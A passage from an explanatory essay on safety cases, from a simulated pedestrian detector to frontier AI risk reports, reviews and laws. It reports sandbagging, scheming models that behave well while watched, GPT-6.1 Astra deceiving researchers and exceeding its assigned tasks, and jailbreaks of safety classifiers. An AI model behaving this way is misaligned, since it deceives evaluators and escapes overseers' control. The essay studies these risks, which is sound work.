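where a is the miss rate on images like those in the tests and b is the miss rate on the rest. The tests put a at 3.2% within 50 metres. If SMIRK missed half of the unfamiliar pedestrians, M would pass the 7% limit once they made up about 8% of the images. Another million images from the same simulator would give a better estimate of a but no information about u or b.

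Some real pedestrians would be unfamiliar to SMIRK. The simulator's catalogue had no girls and no women dressed for road work. SMIRK's operating conditions exclude a person kneeling to change a tyre and two people walking together, though a driver on a country road may meet either. The team gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature and admits that more realistic ones might have changed the results. It also admits that the simulated scenes hardly vary, apart from the clouds.

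Hawkins distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument doesn't support the claim. A film of SMIRK failing to respond to a real pedestrian would be the first kind. The second kind already exists. In earlier work, Borg and others ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results. At least one simulator must have represented real driving poorly in those scenarios, and a developer who had used only one might never have noticed.

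To strengthen this step, Hawkins and colleagues suggest connecting real hardware to the simulation, driving on a test track, and "shadow deployment", in which the new system runs in real conditions while a proven one stays in control. Shadow deployment would be especially useful here because it could measure u and b without anyone relying on SMIRK to brake. It would still need a great many encounters to include the rare ones.

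The developer also needs to know when the car has left its permitted conditions. SMIRK's filter originally processed the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not pick out the plain shapes, which were too small a part of the scene, so the team restricted it to the area around the detected figure. The new version was better at rejecting cones, but it no longer checked the conditions on which the whole argument depends.

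### Did writing the argument expose the gaps?

Defenders of safety cases could point to what the team learned. A formal inspection led the team to add two missing requirements, that SMIRK recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. Tests showed that the detector needed a filter, but also that the filter could not reliably tell cylinders from people at less than 10 metres, so the team switched it off at that range and recorded the weakness in a log that AMLAS requires.

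The critics could point to the finished document, in which the team concludes that it has shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe under its operating conditions. But the 93% target came from an example, one limit changed between the requirement and the results, and the log cited for the test platform contains nothing about whether the platform is representative. None of these problems is visible in the diagrams, which link each claim to its evidence.

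On balance, the exercise exposed more problems than it hid, mainly where AMLAS required a measurement. Where it required a judgement, the team could cite another document instead. The team measured the problem with the construction worker and published the figures, but drew no conclusion from them.

Outsiders can find these weaknesses only because the team released its code, images and results. Releasing them was difficult because the industrial partners did not want their names attached to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the work. The team removed most traces of which company had done what. A manufacturer with a real product would have stronger reasons for secrecy, so its safety case would probably get less scrutiny than this demonstration did.

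### Guidance for learned components in 2025 and 2026

The car industry has had its own guidance since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It covers AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds, and describes the properties a developer can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

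ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a learned model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Engineers assess the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs under ISO 26262. BSI, Britain's standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), so developers now have an example closer to SMIRK.

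The new guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, doesn't settle how to set a target like the 93% that SMIRK's team chose. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the guidance assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the component, and that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, also warn that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

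According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, the new guidance makes simulation an essential part of the evidence, so the step from tests to the road matters even more. The guidance also requires safety work to continue after release, which gives developers a chance to find the pedestrians their simulator lacked. AMLAS is weaker on this point, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises it for concentrating on the period before release. AMLAS required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence for that period alone, even for a road as empty as SMIRK's. Developers are meanwhile moving to components that are harder to specify, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the remedies in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

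The European aviation regulator began with systems that assist a person. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the regulator's concept paper as the first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning at that level. Starting there is cautious, but it makes the safety argument depend on how well people supervise the machine.

Health care has used safety cases mostly for devices and software in general. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended them for infusion pumps after many incidents, but that nobody had since evaluated the effect on patients. England's health service requires them for health software but enforces this only for systems that connect directly to the national infrastructure. Sujan and Habli think medicine could supply the missing evidence on whether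 safety cases improve outcomes, because harm to patients is common enough to count.

### Testing the reviewers

There is even less evidence about whether reviewers can tell a good argument from a bad one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Interviews can show how reviewers reach their judgments, but they can't measure how often those judgments are correct.

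*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts raised about real safety arguments into seven categories. The researchers searched two decades of publications and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no doubts. Even after including their own arguments for small drones, they had only six arguments to study. Published safety cases may leave out doubts that engineers discussed in private, but the shortage of recorded doubts fits Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias.

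*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes that language models do some of the reviewing, using criteria such as whether a reader can link each claim to its evidence and whether the argument is circular. This might relieve the shortage of reviewers. But the claim about SMIRK's test platform cites a document about something else, and a reviewer, human or machine, can discover this only by opening the document.

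SMIRK's safety case would be a good test for both kinds of reviewer. Researchers could give it to them without comment and count how many notice the changed limit and the construction worker.

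## Frontier AI: what developers' safety arguments can support

SMIRK had a single task on an empty road, so its makers could list the conditions it would operate in. Nobody can do that for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. People use the same model to write software, summarise contracts and ask about chemistry. No engineering standard specifies how a company must build such a model or which test scores the model must reach, and the company usually decides for itself whether to release it.

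### How safety cases reached frontier AI

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* that AI developers borrow the safety case from older industries. They expected companies and regulators to face difficult decisions about whether to train and release more capable models. They suggested that a developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, people might have to defer to other AI systems that had earned their trust.

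Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, started from the companies' own safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. Sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework, and four had done so. A company could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model if it had set the thresholds for precautions too high. A safety case for each model would have to justify the thresholds as well as show that the company had kept to them. Buhl and colleagues also gave the usual reasons for preferring arguments to rules, but cited Leveson's criticisms and conceded there was little evidence that safety cases work.

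Their sketch sets a target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the flawed-argument formula, a reviewer who sees a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument could accept that figure only if the yearly chance of such an event under a flawed argument were below 1 in 100,000. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, argued instead for "no unacceptable cyber risk". They avoided numerical targets because nobody could yet evaluate them reliably.

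### From "cannot help with this attack" to a release

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Goemans and colleagues, four of whom worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote one for hacking. The leading models of late 2026 are too good at hacking for this argument to work, but a developer would follow the same steps for any capability its model still lacks.

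Suppose a developer claims that its new model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into familiar and novel kinds, and for the familiar ones it lists combinations of attacker, method and target. One combination is a technically minded beginner breaking into the computers of a power grid, and the developer claims that the model cannot materially help with this. It then tests the model on the easiest combinations, reasoning that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to enable a harder one. That step is open to doubt, because a model might save an expert weeks of work on an attack that no beginner could finish. Goemans and colleagues do not cover attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent, which they leave to later research.

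Testers can't attack a real grid, so they use proxy tasks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, someone hides a string of characters in a computer system, and the solver has to use hacking skills to reach it. One set of exercises tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them.

The developer also needs to know what score would be worrying, so it asks people to try the same exercises. Suppose beginners with only an internet connection solve 5 out of 50, and apprentices in computer security solve 20. With the model's help, beginners solve 8. The testers also give the model hacking tools and let it work alone, since an attacker could do the same, and it solves 6. Both results are well below 20, so the developer concludes that the model does not raise a beginner to an apprentice's level.

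That conclusion supports releasing the model only if the exercises predict success against a real grid, the list of attacks doesn't leave out an easier one, and the tests drew out everything the model can do. Much of the support for these claims is expert opinion. Nobody can test for novel attacks, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. It also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

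### Why low scores can mislead

An inability argument treats the model's failures as evidence of safety, whereas the window crawler's failed pad test counted against its maker. Careless testing therefore makes the model look safer. Goemans and colleagues warn that testers may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly. To account for the most serious attackers, they want testers to keep improving the prompts, the tools and the model's training on similar tasks until further effort brings little gain. Specialists call this work elicitation.

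The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each of a model's attempts has an independent 2% chance of success. Testers who make ten attempts have an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 300 is almost certain to see a success.

A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had sections on whether the company's Claude models recognise tests and whether sandbagging could distort the results. Training the model on correct solutions is a partial check, because a model that was hiding an ability would probably start to show it. But this can fail if the examples are poor, and a hostile government may have better ones than the developer.

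Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time, because people build better tools around a released model, and these make it more capable without any change by its developer. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore includes a margin for a year of such improvements, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

Anthropic's trials on biological weapons showed that one such argument was ceasing to hold. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans, and the internet-only group scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times that score.

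| Model | Score with the model's help | Multiple of the control score | Range implied by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |

Sonnet 4's whole range is below the threshold, and Anthropic still relies on an inability argument for that model. Opus 4's best estimate was also below the threshold, but part of its range was not. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical mistakes, which is somewhat reassuring. The result was ambiguous, and Anthropic interpreted it cautiously. It decided that it could no longer rule out the danger, and it put Opus 4 and its successors of similar capability under stronger safeguards.

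### Arguing from safeguards

Once a model has dangerous knowledge, the developer has to argue that people can't obtain it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) begins with a red team, a group the developer pays to try to get around the safeguards. The developer records how many harmful requests each member gets answered for a given amount of effort, and adds time for the accounts it would have banned. It then estimates how long would-be attackers would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed.

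Suppose 100 beginners a year seriously attempt an attack. Ninety give up after a month, and ten persist for a year.

| | Chance of success after a month | Chance of success after a year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Model without safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.19 |
| Model with safeguards | 0 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 |

In this example, the safeguards cut the model's added risk from 0.18 successful attacks a year to 0.01. The developer compares the added risk with a limit it set in advance, keeps testing after release, and repairs the safeguards before the estimated risk passes the limit. The red team's results are measurements, but the number of attackers and their patience are mostly expert guesses. The argument also depends on the less obvious claims that the safeguards in use are at least as strong as those the red team attacked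 and that the developer will keep them in place.

Anthropic argued along similar lines in February 2026. Its newer models work behind classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block help with biological weapons. The company pays up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any question in the area, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part. It knew of no such method in public circulation since May 2025. It assumed that a beginner would need help over weeks or months, so a brief gap in the safeguards would matter little, and acknowledged that it would be less confident if that was wrong. It also disclosed that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its own testers found. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

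In August, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations with Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls this the most serious matter in the company's second risk report. Anthropic wrote the February argument during this gap. In it, the company described a classifier outage as worse than a period with a public jailbreak and said it expected outages to be rare. It also described regular checks that the classifiers blocked the same content on Amazon's and Google's cloud services as on its own.

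The gap was in the contractors' channel, not the public service, which limits the danger. But the bug bounty could only show that the classifiers were hard to beat where they were running. The separate claim that they were running everywhere was false. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its rating for this risk.

### What METR disputed

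Anthropic had started publishing such arguments as practice. In a report for the company that October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside one by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and says Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy.

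METR's most detailed published disagreement is with a different part of the February 2026 report. There, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in AI or other key fields, so the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. The worry is that automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, or produce dangerous AI faster than people could respond.

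Anthropic's tests could no longer support this claim. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of research exercises. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6, which the designer had chosen by judgement. Anthropic could rule out parity with an entry-level researcher only if the score was below that threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The February report stated that none believed it could.

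METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

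Asking people to reconsider only when their answers are worrying can clearly lead to confirmation bias, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. The form had other problems. Respondents read at the start that the company would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an answer from someone who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. Because of its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

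METR also objected to the argument's logic, and better survey answers would not have resolved that objection. Progress could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI ran every experiment and people chose only the direction of the research. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without giving reasons for doing so.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed, and nobody could have had the evidence from public use before the launch. The formal review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026, too late to affect the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, but it neither did so nor removed anything.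 METR hopes to end such vetoes.

By August, Anthropic was reporting on partial automation too. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It rated the risk low, but with less confidence than before, because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

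### What the companies' frameworks require

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for one of these reports every three to six months, covering all the company's models, including those it uses only internally. The policy also recommends that all developers in the industry provide "a strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that its own argument was strong enough. The company promises only to "work towards" regular outside review, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

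Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, allowed the release of a model that had reached certain capability levels for misuse or AI research only if the company's own reviewers found its safety case adequate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how the company would argue that a model was safe from misuse. It would rely on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities for as long as it could, and on safeguards once the model had them.

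OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has not specifically required safety cases. It allows release, and in some circumstances further development, only if risks are reduced to a set level. In practice, this may differ little from requiring a safety case, because in all three companies the people who wrote the threshold also decide whether a model has met it, and they can rewrite it.

### The model OpenAI shelved

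OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

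So bad test results can stop a launch, even when a company has set a date and no regulator has objected. However, OpenAI had relatively little to lose by stopping this launch, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before. It would have lost far more by withdrawing a model that customers depended on.

The public also doesn't know what standard the model had to meet or how far it fell short. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused Oklo's reactor, it published a letter listing the gaps, so other developers could learn what it expected. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where its testers could see it, but a model that hid the same tendencies during testing might have passed.

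A developer may also keep using a model it decides not to release. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, "Model 2", with no plans to release it. Axios reports that the model appears to be more powerful than the company's best released model. A safety argument limited to public releases would not cover it, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that risk reports include internal models.

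### Greenblatt's case against relying on safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will manage a strong safety argument for AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all intellectual work. If they build such AI within four years, he puts their chance of producing a "high-assurance" safety case at under 20%. Such a case would keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below something like 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

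Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is that the company would have to show that the best-equipped governments could not steal the model even if they made it a top priority. He thinks no company is likely to achieve that in four years, at least without crippling its own work.

The other main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI system hides its own aims and behaves well while people are watching. Greenblatt thinks scheming is reasonably likely to begin with, and that current tests can't rule it out. He might lower his estimate to about 3% if the system's design, the experiments and its observed behaviour all looked reassuring, but he sees only about a 15% chance of getting such reassuring evidence. Even 3% is twelve times his limit, so the company would need further strong evidence from elsewhere. Earlier AI systems might speed up safety research. On optimistic assumptions, he estimates they would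 add six years' worth of work, but five of those years would come from systems so capable that they would need strong safety cases themselves.

If a company fails to make its safety case, he doesn't expect it to stop, because a pause of several years would destroy its position. He also doesn't think a relatively careful company should always stop, since it may be able to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. If he is right, a company will disregard an inconvenient safety case if no outsider enforces it.

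These percentages are one person's judgement, and a reader who thinks scheming is less likely will judge the task to be easier. Greenblatt considers a 5% limit more feasible, though he thinks the security problem would remain. His argument about enforcement doesn't depend on these estimates.

Greenblatt also objects to safety cases because he thinks a researcher who sets out to argue that a model is safe will reason less honestly than one who sets out to learn how dangerous it is. He would rather have companies collect and publish evidence about risk, particularly evidence of danger that outsiders can check. He worries about tests that could support a safety case but would change nobody's plans if they pointed to danger. OpenAI's decision in September is one counterexample.

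Anthropic's survey illustrates his point about honesty, since Anthropic had told respondents which capabilities it did not expect. But the survey appeared in a risk report, the format that he and some other sceptics prefer to a safety case, so changing the format evidently doesn't remove the temptation.

### Writing the argument too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the same work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but they want AI developers to use safety cases properly. They are at the University of York, a centre of research on the method. In their view, developers start most safety cases for frontier AI after finishing the model, and then argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

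Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft. Engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, but their safety argument also rests on decisions they made throughout its design to prevent accidents. An AI developer could record why it removed texts about biological weapons from the training data, or why it chose a design whose reasoning people can read. It would keep a log of hazards from the start, reduce the risk from each as far as practicable, and name somebody responsible for the remaining risk. They warn that a developer that waits until the end to write its safety case may produce "paper safety", a document that simply approves a decision somebody has already made. They read Greenblatt's complaint as an objection to this kind of safety case, and think that writing the case throughout development would largely answer it.

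They find a smaller fault in the hacking template. Its claim about novel attacks rests on evidence of monitoring, with no argument that monitoring is enough. The criticism is fair, because this is the template's weakest point.

Starting the safety argument earlier would help in at least one way. A hazard log kept from the start of work on the classifiers might have included an entry for each place where people could use Claude, so someone would have had to consider contractors. But starting early would probably help less than it does in aviation, because developers can't calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will withstand a bird. They still have to find out by testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods used for older systems may not carry over. An earlier start would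 also leave Greenblatt's doubts about scheming and theft unresolved.

### What a failed attempt is good for

Defenders reply that an argument can be useful even if it fails. Buhl and colleagues expect that setting out the reasoning will help developers and outsiders spot gaps in it. Joshua Clymer, who led both Clymer papers, says he expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. For example, trying to write a complete safety case made him notice that a fault could be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use the system.

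METR's review supports them. Because Anthropic had stated a claim and cited the survey as evidence, METR could say exactly what was missing. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer option for chances below 1%, and measurements that would give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. A bare statement that the risk was very low would have given METR much less to correct. However, the argument's failure had no effect on the model, which was already on sale.

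Opinions differ on when stronger arguments will be possible. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would need significant research breakthroughs. Clymer has said companies could already give high assurance against the misuse of current models for chemical and biological weapons, because contractors had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards with little success. The gap in the classifiers suggests he was too optimistic, since those attacks could not test a channel that had no safeguards.

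Clymer expects that AI far beyond human ability will have no high-assurance safety case for at least five years. But he thinks a couple of years of careful research could make developers more than 90% confident that such a system is safe. They would start with a system they had good reason to trust, have it help build and check a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. If there were ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. The roughly 10% chance of failure is forty times the limit Greenblatt has in mind.

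## Frontier AI law: whether to require arguments, rules or both

Greenblatt expects companies to disregard an inconvenient safety case if no outsider enforces it. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had laws on frontier AI, but none required companies to get official approval before releasing a model. The laws mostly turned the companies' own safety policies into legal duties.

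### What the laws require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each such company must publish and follow a framework that describes how the company approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing risks, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft.

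The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A company that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it has obeyed the law. Buhl and colleagues saw the same weakness in the voluntary frameworks.

SB 53 also has some prescriptive rules. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the act excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. The office reviews the incident reports but cannot stop a release.

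New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and model reports in the two laws as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to explain how it "approaches" each matter, while New York requires it to explain "in detail" how it "handles" each one, according to Public.law's copy of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Illinois has enacted a law of the same general kind, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise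 Institute, a think tank.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety argument. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice from July 2025. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares the code's duties to those in the American state laws. But the code also requires a model report in which the company justifies its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. The company chooses the criteria for "acceptable" and sends the report to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't need the office's approval before releasing the model. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer or tell it to restrict or withdraw a model.

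| Measure | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Framework, and a report justifying each model's risk | AI Office | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but doesn't approve it first |
| SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, in more detail | The public and the new state office | None |
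| Federal order of June 2026 | Early access to the model, if the company agrees | National Security Agency and other agencies | None in the order itself |

### Promises that become binding

A law that makes companies keep their safety promises gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding precautions to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

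Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgements, but his account suggests a risk in attaching a hard rule to an inability argument. If a finding of danger automatically stops the company's work, the people responsible for that finding have a strong reason not to make it, and the rule increases confirmation bias in the argument it depends on.

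Companies also interpret their own policies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher reports that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its framework, but nobody was responsible for settling such a dispute before the release.

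The fines are also small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was reportedly taking in nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations, according to a summary of the bill on BillTrack50.

### Federal control without a published standard

The US federal government had no comparable statute in 2026, but it interfered in releases more directly than any of the states. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, which would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with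 other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order invokes none.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls forced Anthropic to remove the models from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government wanted to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch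 twelve days after the limited release.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in September. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

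A developer in this position has no rule to follow and no public goal to argue towards. The government may have had good reasons to act, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government has published nothing like the refusal letter for Oklo's reactor, so OpenAI's competitors can't learn from the GPT-5.6 decision what evidence would have avoided the delay. The secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the government treats companies equally, which matters because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

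### Bills that would let officials refuse

Three bills before Congress would give this power a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What a developer must satisfy |
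|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licensing system, with approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that the government sets |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft would apply before a company uses a model internally as well as before release, so it would cover a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues note that the regulator could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

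Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. OpenAI went from previewing GPT-5.6 to launching GPT-6 Astra in less than three months. Any technical standard written into the bill would therefore be several generations old by the time it applied, which is a good reason to leave such details to a regulator.

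Senate negotiators have been working on a different compromise. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that version and the federal regulator was weak, California and New York could not make up for it with their own laws.

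### Compute thresholds

All these laws need some way to decide which models they cover. California counts the computing operations that went into training. Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each piece of text, and D the number of pieces in the training data. A model that uses 200 billion parameters and learns from 50 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. With twice as much text, it would be above the threshold. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and other training.

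This trigger is convenient because a company can predict the number before training starts but can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to value both early prediction and outside checking when it reviews the definition.

But the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, most of its 2026 Claude models are not legally "frontier models" in California.

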